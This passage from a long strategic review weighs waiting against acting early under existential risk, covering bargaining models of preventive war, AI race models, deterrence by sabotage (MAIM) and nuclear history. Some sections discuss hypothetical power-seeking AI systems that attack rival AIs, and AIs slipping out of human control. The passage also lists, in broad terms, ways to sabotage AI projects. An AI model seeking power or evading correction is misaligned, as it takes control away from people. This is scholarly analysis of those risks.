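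Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils by placing civilisation under a single entity that manages the risks. That is the argument for acting early, so his scepticism is a stronger objection to the hope that a divided world will become safe by itself than to early action.

He has more respect for an economic argument that Aschenbrenner first made and later developed with Trammell. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying, so they should be willing to give up more of their income for safety. The yearly risk may rise while people are too poor to give up much, then fall as they spend more on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that some economists expect for pollution.

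In an illustrative simulation where the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, humanity has roughly a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. The result depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption always added the same amount to people's welfare, the yearly risk would fall only in inverse proportion to time, and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

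The model also gives a reason not to freeze all technology during a long deliberation. Existing dangers would remain, and nobody would develop better protection against them. Even if the world went back to the technology of 1924, when the risk may have been much lower, people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again. In a 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high.

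This argument is much weaker against a pause on superintelligence alone, because it concerns technology as a whole. The paper accepts that governments can reduce risk by holding back particular dangerous technologies while encouraging protective ones. It also finds that faster growth may increase or decrease step risk, depending on the details.

A more serious problem for a multipolar world is that their model has one planner, who weighs safety against consumption for everyone. Rival governments don't behave like this. Thorstad notes that each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others. Carl Shulman, commenting on Aschenbrenner's first draft in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, adds that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are. *Time of perils* quotes Shulman as expecting the risk to approach zero within a few centuries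 if civilisation survives, but wealth alone probably won't bring that about while the great powers fear one another.

### When nobody knows the risk

Using the average of the plausible yearly risks can greatly underestimate the chance of surviving a long wait. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Over 1,000 years, the world almost certainly perishes in the first case and has a 90% chance of surviving in the second, so the overall chance of survival is about 45%. Someone who used the average risk of 0.505% would calculate a chance of less than 1%. For a ten-year pause, both methods give about 95%.

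Waiting would not quickly reveal which case was true. After ten years without a catastrophe, the chance that the risk was the lower one would have risen only from 50% to 52%, and after a century to 73%. People deliberating for a decade would therefore have to judge the danger from near misses, changes in weapons and the behaviour of governments.

### Waiting compared with acting

Suppose a coalition could end the rivalry at once, but the attempt had a probability q of causing a catastrophe. Assume for the moment that success would remove all further danger, and that the future would be equally good whether the coalition acted or waited. Waiting T years would then be safer only while the risk accumulated over those years, 1 − (1 − r)^T, was below q.

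If q is 20%, waiting becomes as risky as acting early after about 22 years when the yearly risk is 1%, and after about 223 years when it is 0.1%. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, this takes 50 years. These inputs are invented, but the examples show that someone who thinks early action is quite dangerous can still prefer it to a wait of several centuries. They also show how much people can gain by making rivalry safer, since halving the yearly risk roughly doubles the time for which waiting is the better bet.

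This comparison makes waiting look too safe if a dangerous step still comes at the end. Suppose building superintelligence today would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and each year of safety work would cut the remaining chance by a tenth. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best time to build it would be in about 8 years, with an 84% chance of getting through both the wait and the step. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, it would be in about 29 years, with a 96% chance. After those points, another year of waiting would add more danger than it removed.

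In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If they can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 if it arrives and they survive, launching it at once increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. When he assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

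But ordinary deaths don't end humanity's deliberation, so people who care mainly about later generations should count them very differently. Bostrom notes that he argued in earlier work that even very long delays could be worthwhile from that point of view if they lowered existential risk.

Early action also looks worse if deliberation among several powers would lead to a better future. Let v be the value of the future under a single power, as a fraction of its value after such a deliberation, and let s be the yearly risk that remains under that power. Acting is the better bet only if:

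(1 − q) × (1 − s)^T × v > (1 − r)^T

With q at 20% and r at 1% again, the break-even point moves from 22 years to 33 if the future under a single power is worth 90% as much. If that power also faces a 0.2% yearly risk, for example from its own AI systems, the break-even point moves to 41 years. With that same yearly risk, but a future worth only half as much, perhaps because the winner might never allow an open debate, it is about 114 years. If the single power is no safer than the rivalry it replaced, early action is never the better bet. However, deliberation among rivals might end in a bad bargain, in which case v could be greater than 1.

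These numbers have to come from outside the arithmetic. Estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war differ widely, and there is no record of rival powers living with superintelligence. The people best placed to estimate q may be the ones who want to act, and v is largely a moral judgement. The numbers also depend on what governments do. If a government's preparations to dominate its rivals made them more likely to strike first, and so raised the yearly risk from 0.1% to 1%, the original break-even point would fall from 223 years to 22. Acting early might then look justified because the government's own preparations had increased the danger.

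## Strategic models of preventive attack and of deterrence by sabotage

A government that prepares to dominate its rivals makes war more likely only if those rivals would attack to stop it. Theories of war explain why they might attack even if every government would prefer a deal. Some writers on AI conclude from these theories that a race to superintelligence would endanger everyone in it, including the winner. Others think rivals could prevent such a race by threatening to sabotage whoever tried to win it.

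### Why a shift in power can cause a war that nobody wants

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two states would fight over something when war leaves them with less to share. Both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division the war would have produced.

Suppose an established power and a rising power both want a piece of territory. With invented numbers, say the established power has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 15% of the territory's value. Fighting is therefore worth 45% of the territory to the established power and 25% to the rising one, so both prefer any deal that gives the established power between 45% and 75%. More generally, if the established power's chance of winning is p, and war would cost it c and the rising power d, both sides prefer any deal that gives the established power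 a share between p − c and p + d, and such a deal exists whenever war is costly to either side.

States may still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about who would win a war. If each side thought it had an 80% chance, each would insist on at least 65% of the territory, and no division could satisfy both. They can't resolve the disagreement just by telling each other how strong they are, because each gains from exaggerating. Powerful AI could make this worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI systems as they would count missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its computers.

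Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a commitment problem can cause war even if both sides know everything about each other. Suppose the rising power will have much better AI in a year, which will cut the established power's chance of winning a war from 60% to 10%. The rising power could promise never to take more than half the territory. But once it had the new AI, it could break that promise and demand nearly everything, and its rival would have little hope of winning a war over it.

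To see why the established power might attack, suppose the coming year accounts for 5% of the territory's total value. The rising power can hand over all of that year's value now. After the shift in power, the established power can expect about 10% of the remaining 95%, if the two sides split evenly what they save by not fighting. Peace is therefore worth about 14.5% of the total value to the established power, while attacking now is worth 45%. So it attacks, although both sides would prefer an equal split that they could rely on.

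| Established power's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of attacking now | Best it can expect from peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 60% to 50% in a year | 15% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Falls from 60% to 10% in a year | 15% | 45% | 14.5% |
| Falls from 60% to 10% over ten years | 15% | 45% | 46% |
| Falls from 60% to 10% in a year | 50% | 10% | 14.5% |

Attacking is worthwhile only when the shift in power is large and fast and the losses from war would not be too great. If the same shift takes ten years, the rising power can keep the peace by giving up all of each year's benefit while its rival can still fight, which in this example is just enough to prevent an attack. If each side would lose the equivalent of half of what is at stake, as it easily might in a war between nuclear powers, the established power is better off accepting its decline.

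The result also depends on three assumptions: the established power sees the shift coming, an attack can prevent it, and nothing can make the rising power keep its promises. People who doubt that AI will lead to preventive war usually reject one of these assumptions. The rising power can already be the stronger one. If the United States, which is stronger than China, were about to build superintelligence, it would be the rising power and China would have the reason to attack.

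### The security dilemma

When a state acts to protect itself, it can also unintentionally make other states less secure, so that they arm in response. Robert Jervis examined this problem in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978). He argued that its severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether other states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

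If defence is easier than attack and defensive weapons are recognisable, a peaceful country can arm itself without alarming others. If attack is easier and preparations for attack and defence look the same, even peaceful countries have reason to fear each other and to strike early in a crisis. The mixed cases are less dangerous than this second one. When attack is easier but offensive weapons are recognisable, states get some warning of an aggressor. When defence is easier but the preparations look the same, states can wait to see what a rival does before responding.

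AI scores badly on the second variable, because the same system can find software flaws for someone who wants to repair them or someone who wants to exploit them. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. But they think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to recognise, since it would need the very largest data centres. They add that this could change if developers learned to train such a system across many smaller sites, or with much less computing power. Even now, a rival that can see the data centres may be unable to tell a new product from a bid for dominance, because companies also use large data centres to train the best models they sell.

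### One survivor or many

States can threaten one another and negotiate. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a harsher case, in which AI systems seek power for themselves and cannot bargain. They call the question of whether one or several of these systems would survive "the polarity problem".

In their simplest model, the first AI to become powerful enough starts preparing an attack that would permanently disable its rivals. A second AI reaches the same level some time later and starts preparing a defence. Only one survives if:

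attack time < lag + defence time

The time each AI takes to become powerful doesn't affect the outcome, because it delays the attack and the defence equally. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second AI is 15 days behind. Its defence is ready on day 18, so both survive. If an attack takes only 6 days, a second AI that is two months behind loses before it can do anything. The second AI has to prepare its defence faster than its rival prepares an attack, because it starts later. In one of the paper's examples, someone who expects the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days should give a probability of at least 92% to only one AI surviving.

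Several AIs are more likely to survive if each can choose whether to attack. An AI that would lose little by failing has reason to attack even at poor odds, so retaliation and lost trade are important deterrents. An AI that isn't sure it is in the lead has more reason to defend itself, since a rival may be about to strike. Extra rivals also discourage attacks, because an attacker has to beat all of them. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of beating each of five rivals would have only a 59% chance of beating them all.

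Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that people would be safer if several AIs survived rather than one, provided the AIs did not fight for long. If each AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single survivor gives humanity a 10% chance, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side. But this comparison depends on the AIs' values varying independently. If companies had trained the AIs by similar methods, they might all go wrong in the same way, and a large population would be no safer than a single survivor.

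In this model, uncertainty about who is ahead makes an attack less likely, but in Fearon's it can cause a war. The results differ because Fearon's states can make deals, while Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a commitment problem prevents their AIs from doing so, since the leader would still gain by attacking after the other had made concessions. Rivals should therefore want to know each other's strength if they can reach a lasting agreement, but may be safer not knowing if they can't.

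### Whether it makes sense to race

"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early mathematical model of an AI race in which several teams each choose how careful to be. Care slows a team down, the fastest team wins, and a careless winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The danger can rise as more teams join and as they become more averse to a rival winning. It also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because close competitors then know they have to cut corners. The model leaves out war, sabotage and treaties, so a team that is falling behind can respond only by taking more risks.

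Katzke and Futerman bring war and treaties back into the analysis. They address people who want the United States to race, such as the congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

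The United States could race to build superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack only if China had not noticed the technology's importance, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. If China hadn't noticed, the United States would have no need to race. A project of that size would be very hard to keep secret. And if China thought it could win, the contest would be too close for either side to spend time on safety. Racing would also gain the United States little if China could steal the results, and security good enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack.

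The winner could still lose control of its AI or fall to a coup by whoever commanded that AI. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would probably have to improve extremely fast for anyone to gain such a lead, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it.

Governments might race in spite of all this. In an example from the paper, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider defeat by China as bad as human extinction, they will go ahead. Whether two such governments can stop each other depends on what kind of game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think they are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs to one government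 are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. That is why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could work without perfect inspection. But the threshold depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the government would need to be more than 50% confident, and if it were 10, holding back would never be the better choice. So leaders who believe they can win safely will not think they are in a trust dilemma.

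Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use more cautious payoffs and run into this difficulty. They set the value of winning alone equal to that of mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly correct, but under their payoffs racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival might race. Their case therefore depends on the further claim that a country makes its rivals less likely to race by holding back. They defend this claim by arguing that no full race was yet under way in 2025, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. They add that the United States, by racing, might create the competitor it feared.

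Rendall and colleagues took a similar view in October 2026. They wrote that China did not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and warned that American talk of a race could change that. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to preventive war, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives and an attack might not destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also judged preventive war unlikely. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival's data centres.

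If governments will not believe that a decisive advantage is possible until someone has it, they are less likely to attack preventively, but they also have less reason to agree on restraint in the AI race.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of preventive attack could itself keep the peace. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence.

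Rivals have a reason to sabotage the project whether or not they expect it to go well. If the state loses control of its AI, they may die along with everyone else, and if it keeps control, it can dictate terms to them. Every government can foresee this sabotage, so none should think the project worth attempting. In terms of the bargaining model, MAIM prevents war by preventing the shift in power that could lead to it.

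Saboteurs could choose from a range of measures, which Hendrycks and colleagues arrange as an escalation ladder:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling cooling systems or power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the plants that power them |
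| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They expect the lower steps to be enough. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which makes sabotage easy to disguise, and a blackmailed employee could tamper with the data. Building data centres underground to protect them would take three to five times as long and might cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff would still be a threat, and rivals could attack during construction.

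Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default, because states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other's projects. But they do not expect it to remain stable without help. Each power has to know that the others are ready to act and roughly in what order, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They should also be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service, which would require some form of inspection, and the threat of sabotage gives them leverage to demand it. A joint off-switch, similar to mutually assured compute destruction, could replace some of the one-sided threats.

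Terrorists may not respond to threats, so governments would have to keep advanced chips and the most dangerous models out of their hands. The powers would still compete in trade, chipmaking and ordinary weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call this plan the "Multipolar Strategy". They offer it as an alternative to a national project to dominate the world and to a voluntary pause, which they think states would break.

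They insist that they are describing a situation, not calling for attacks on data centres. That is partly fair, since people could analyse nuclear deterrence in the Cold War without wanting a nuclear war. But they also advise governments to improve their ability to sabotage AI projects, which would make the threat of sabotage more effective than it is now. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that sabotage will stop any one country from building superintelligence alone from the judgement that this would be good. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

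MAIM also differs from mutual assured destruction in when a government has to act, which matters for the risk of war. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, so nobody has to act unless someone attacks. Under MAIM, a government has to act first, against a country that has not yet harmed it, based on a forecast of what an unfinished AI will be able to do.

### Would the threat work?

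Delaney's estimates give MAIM about a 25% chance of working if the United States leads and China has to stop it. This is the product of three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If China carries out such attacks, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

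The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China will sabotage American AI and the United States will refuse to back down, which is the path most likely to end in war. In the remaining 58% of cases, China either doesn't see the danger or doesn't act on it in time. MAIM could therefore fail through Chinese inaction as well as through war, though these figures are one researcher's judgement.

China might fail to see the danger, because many influential people there doubt that current AI methods will lead to superintelligence, and because spies who can steal a company's plans can't necessarily predict what its next model will do. A sudden advance could also be over before anyone reacted. But Delaney notes that American AI companies are probably not secure enough to keep Chinese intelligence out, and that even a very fast takeoff would probably take months or years. The danger might also be smaller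 than China feared. Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures that nuclear powers could take to protect their weapons. If he is right, a country with a good nuclear deterrent needs MAIM much less, and a multipolar world might be stable without it.

Even a government that sees the danger may not know when to act. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a leading state could keep expanding its data centres without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Delaney gives some replies, drawing partly on a response to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One is that vague threats can work. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility makes it more careful. Another is that a rival could show where its limits are by starting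 with minor sabotage and increasing the pressure.

This second reply fits poorly with the advantages of secrecy, because it is hard for one act of sabotage to be both deniable and a clear warning. If China sabotages a training run and the developers blame a bug, they learn nothing about China's limits. They might also blame China for a failure that a bug caused.

Sabotage may also delay rivals for less time than its supporters hope. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between countries that are good at them. A government that took the threat seriously would guard its data centres closely and might have thousands of AIs looking for weaknesses to repair. If these defences worked, its rivals could attack only with missiles. Delaney replies that AI hardware is still concentrated in a few vulnerable places, and that hardening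 it would take time, during which China might catch up. He adds that if China merely claimed to have planted a hidden flaw in an American model, the US armed forces might be afraid to use that model.

In the bargaining model, an attack is worthwhile because it prevents the shift in power. Sabotage that delays the shift by six months is worth much less, unless the saboteur can keep repeating it or the two sides use the time to reach an agreement.

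The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent. Data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armies, so the country under attack might think its enemy intended far more than a delay. Its leaders might also have publicly promised to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government firing missiles at a building because it wrongly believes its rival has hidden an advanced AI project there. They also note that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. A leader who has never taken it seriously will not be deterred, and will be surprised by the attack.

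Supporters answer that both sides would have strong reasons to stop well short of nuclear war. Delaney thinks most Americans care far more about avoiding a world war than about dominating China. He expects that if China were frightened enough to attack American projects, it would also accept limits on its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to agree to limits. American leaders could say they were slowing down because of their own safety concerns. This is plausible, but people who have just been attacked often prefer revenge to a sensible compromise.

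Much less work has examined cases with three or more powers. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state should expect sabotage if any rival finds its project intolerable, which in effect gives every capable rival a veto. If each rival independently had a 20% chance of using it, the chance of sabotage would rise from 20% with one rival to 67% with five. That would deter bids for dominance more strongly, but it would also put safe and useful projects at greater risk. Delaney points out that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has less hope of competing. Russia might therefore wreck a careful understanding between the United States and China. It could also act in secret and let China take the blame. Alternatively, each rival might wait for another to risk retaliation, and none would act.

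### How long it could last

Deterrence by sabotage is probably temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it can slow the most advanced projects, which need enormous data centres, but not the general improvement of chips and algorithms. As these improve, developers will need fewer chips to build the same AI, and will be able to spread the work over many sites. Eventually a dangerous project might be too small to find and too scattered to destroy. If the rivals still threatened each other then, they would probably end up fighting.

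Hendrycks and colleagues agree that the standoff should not go on for decades. They hope that trade and growing wealth will improve relations between the powers, which could then develop superintelligence together, slowly and under joint supervision. They would like the accepted risk of losing control to be close to three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. So MAIM's supporters and critics disagree mainly about how it would end. Neither group expects it to protect a deliberation lasting centuries. At best it might protect the first decade or so, while governments built something more durable.

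A standoff would give researchers longer to work on alignment, but it may not make AI safer in the meantime. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states might train their best AIs to watch, outwit and obstruct the enemy, and an AI that is good at defeating people may be harder to keep under control.

Governments that want MAIM to work would also have to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed to spying and sabotage. Delaney's list of measures that would support MAIM includes avoiding the very highest level of computer security, because rivals who can spy on a project and disable it electronically are less likely to bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise recommend security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists, but not the most determined efforts of a major power. Someone who wanted the United States to win a race would instead recommend the strongest security possible. Weaker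 security would also carry a risk of theft, since a project that China can disable is probably one it can steal from.

### Whether a leader can promise not to use its lead

Making one country's lead less frightening might be an alternative to preventing it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They address the commitment problem directly and find it very difficult to solve if everyone is certain that the United States will soon be able to overpower its rivals.

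The penalties for breaking promises seem large today, but they would mean little to a country that dominated the world. Presidents who break public promises usually lose support among voters and allies. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and allies would have little power to object. A government that sincerely meant to show restraint might also lose the next election, or change its mind because it enjoyed being invincible.

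The United States could not prove its good intentions by spending a great deal of money on reassurance. Such spending works in many disputes because only a sincere state would pay, but a government that secretly planned to conquer its rivals would have even more reason to pay, since it would gain so much if they did nothing until it was ready. Patell and Guest see more promise in arrangements such as escrow, in which the United States would hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its word. But the assets would have to be worth more than world domination, and there is little precedent for such an arrangement.

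The strongest reassurance would be to make conquest impossible. Developers could build AIs that lacked the necessary abilities, or that refused to help overthrow foreign governments whoever gave the order. Patell and Guest suggest that companies start by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. That would be a useful signal but not a guarantee, because developers can't yet make an AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check that nobody had retrained the model and that no secret model existed. And an AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.

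The problem becomes much easier if the rivals are uncertain. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that, if it can, the United States will get that advantage first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their state. The combined chance of disaster is 12.5%. Suppose also that a preventive attack would certainly work but carry a 10% chance of an equally bad nuclear war. The leaders should then attack. If American promises and safeguards lowered the third estimate to 30%, the chance of disaster would fall to 7.5%, and they should wait. These invented numbers illustrate how imperfect reassurance could prevent a war.

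Patell and Guest argue that real governments are likely to be at least this uncertain, and that several weak measures together might be enough. The promise might not have to last forever if the rivals expected to catch up. Patell and Guest criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence without considering whether a state could earn that trust. However, the same uncertainty about the danger weakens MAIM, because a government that doubts the danger is less likely to carry out sabotage.

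A promise to protect a long deliberation would need to survive changes in the AIs as well as changes of government. Today's models already help build their successors, so each would have to refuse to build a successor without the safeguard. Patell and Guest think this would be extremely hard to achieve and dangerous if it worked. A safeguard that no later government could remove might also prevent people from correcting an AI that turned out to have the wrong goals.

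## What history shows about peace among rival powers

### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them too. No other episode comes as close to the choice that a leader in AI might face. The American government could share control of the bomb, use it to subdue the Soviet Union, or let the monopoly run out. It made one formal offer to share control, decided against war, and lost its monopoly.

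Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan for controlling nuclear weapons to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, and no government could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first.

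Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those that discuss the Baruch Plan attribute its failure to the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, American secrecy and domestic politics. According to one, Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. That suspicion was reasonable, because the Soviets would have had to stop their own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and even a disarmed United States would have known how to build more. The leaders may also have been less interested in the plan than its fame suggests. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal article, Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

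Some people wanted the United States to attack or threaten the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. Bertrand Russell suggested several times between 1945 and 1948 that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons. In 1950, after the first Soviet test, the US Navy Secretary publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned him.

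Truman's government had moral objections to preventive war, and it also had very few atomic bombs: nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender. The Red Army could also have overrun much of western Europe. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro therefore does not count these years as unipolar, because Soviet strength on land balanced the American nuclear lead.

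American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence that a country with a decisive lead in AI would hold back, because the United States never had such a lead. The episode is better evidence of how hard it is for a leader to make an offer that its rival can trust. It also shows how badly a leader can misjudge the time it has. Weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for it. Soviet spies had stolen much of the bomb's design. Hatz reports that Ord, drawing on this example, expects the main ideas behind advanced AI to leak even from a project as secure as the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which would leave the leader little time for safety work.

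### Russell's forecast

In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, one of three things would occur by the end of the century: human life would end, humanity would return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would hold all the major weapons of war. None of these had happened by 2000.

One explanation is that Russell was wrong. He thought the quarrel between Russia and the West would lead to an atomic war once Russia had a large stock of bombs. By the 1980s it had tens of thousands, and there had been no such war. Politicians who had once talked about winning a nuclear war came to accept that nobody could, and in 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles. On this reading, a hostile balance can be much more stable than it looks in its first years, even to a brilliant observer,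 and those who now expect AI to produce a single ruling power may be repeating his mistake.

The other explanation is that Russell saw the danger correctly and the world was lucky. He was born in 1872, had watched weapons change faster and faster all his life, and expected this to continue. Instead, the nuclear balance became stable. Weapons still improved after 1951, and the largest hydrogen bombs were about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs of the 1940s, but after the mid-1960s no invention took away either superpower's ability to retaliate.

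The peaceful outcome is strong evidence against Russell's near certainty, but much weaker evidence against a milder version of his view. Suppose someone in 1951 thought the chance of one of his three endings by 2000 was equally likely to be 90% or 20%. Since none of them happened, by 2000 they should have thought there was only an 11% chance that the 90% estimate had been right. If they had considered 50% instead of 90%, they should still have given that estimate a 38% chance of being right.

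If technology helped keep the peace, AI could undo that. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI can combine data from satellites, drones and hacked phones to track targets that depend on moving or hiding, including submarines and many missiles. He expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous whatever policies governments adopt. A power that doubted whether its submarines could survive would again face the situation that worried Russell.

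### Whether the long peace is more than chance

Historians often call the period since 1945 the "long peace". Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, counts an average of one war between great powers per decade over the past five centuries, and arguably none since the Second World War. The main possible exception is the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other. No earlier peace between great powers in those 500 years lasted as long.

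*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests whether chance alone could produce a long peace, using a list of the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new war started every 1.91 years on average, and the sizes of the wars closely fitted a power law, in which most are small and a very few are enormous. If human heights followed a power law with the same average as now, most Americans would be about 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring Americans one by one could go a long time without meeting a giant, even though giants still existed. A long period without an enormous war could likewise happen by chance, even if the risk of one had not fallen.

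Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, a threshold that a quarter of the wars met. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He simulated many alternative histories, keeping the dates of the wars and drawing the size of each at random from the real sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the years after 1940, although nothing in the simulation made war less likely. If large wars continue at their post-war rate, it will take about a century from 2003 to be confident that the peace is not due to chance. If there are no large wars at all, it will take only a few decades less.

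Clauset concludes only that any change after 1945 was not dramatic. Large wars are so rare that his test could easily miss a moderate improvement, and it gives a war between two minor states the same weight as one of equal size between superpowers. Levy's narrower count is stronger evidence of a real change. If great-power wars had kept breaking out at random, on average once a decade, the chance of an 80-year gap would have been about 1 in 3,000. But these wars had become less frequent well before 1945, and at an average of one every 25 years the chance would have been about 4%.

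Other researchers have found a break in the record of war. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) cites studies that place it around 1950 or 1965, and others that identify the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as possible turning points. With so many plausible dates, the data are probably too thin to settle the matter. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, supports the sceptical view. It quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who in 1858 thought war was obviously in decline because Europe had recently gone almost forty years without one.

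The political scientist Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019), which uses the same war data as Clauset, also found no long-term decline in war. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war* (2019), he found that countries started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but not that small wars had become less likely to grow into huge ones. He thinks wars usually become huge because leaders who don't want to lose keep making decisions that each seem reasonable but make the war bigger.

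Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepted most of this and added several wars that the standard data had missed, but he was more hopeful about trade, democracy and international organisations. He pointed out that, with the arguable exception of the conflict in Ukraine, there had been no war between states since 2003, the longest such peace since before Napoleon. Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war in September 2020, two months after he published this, and Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

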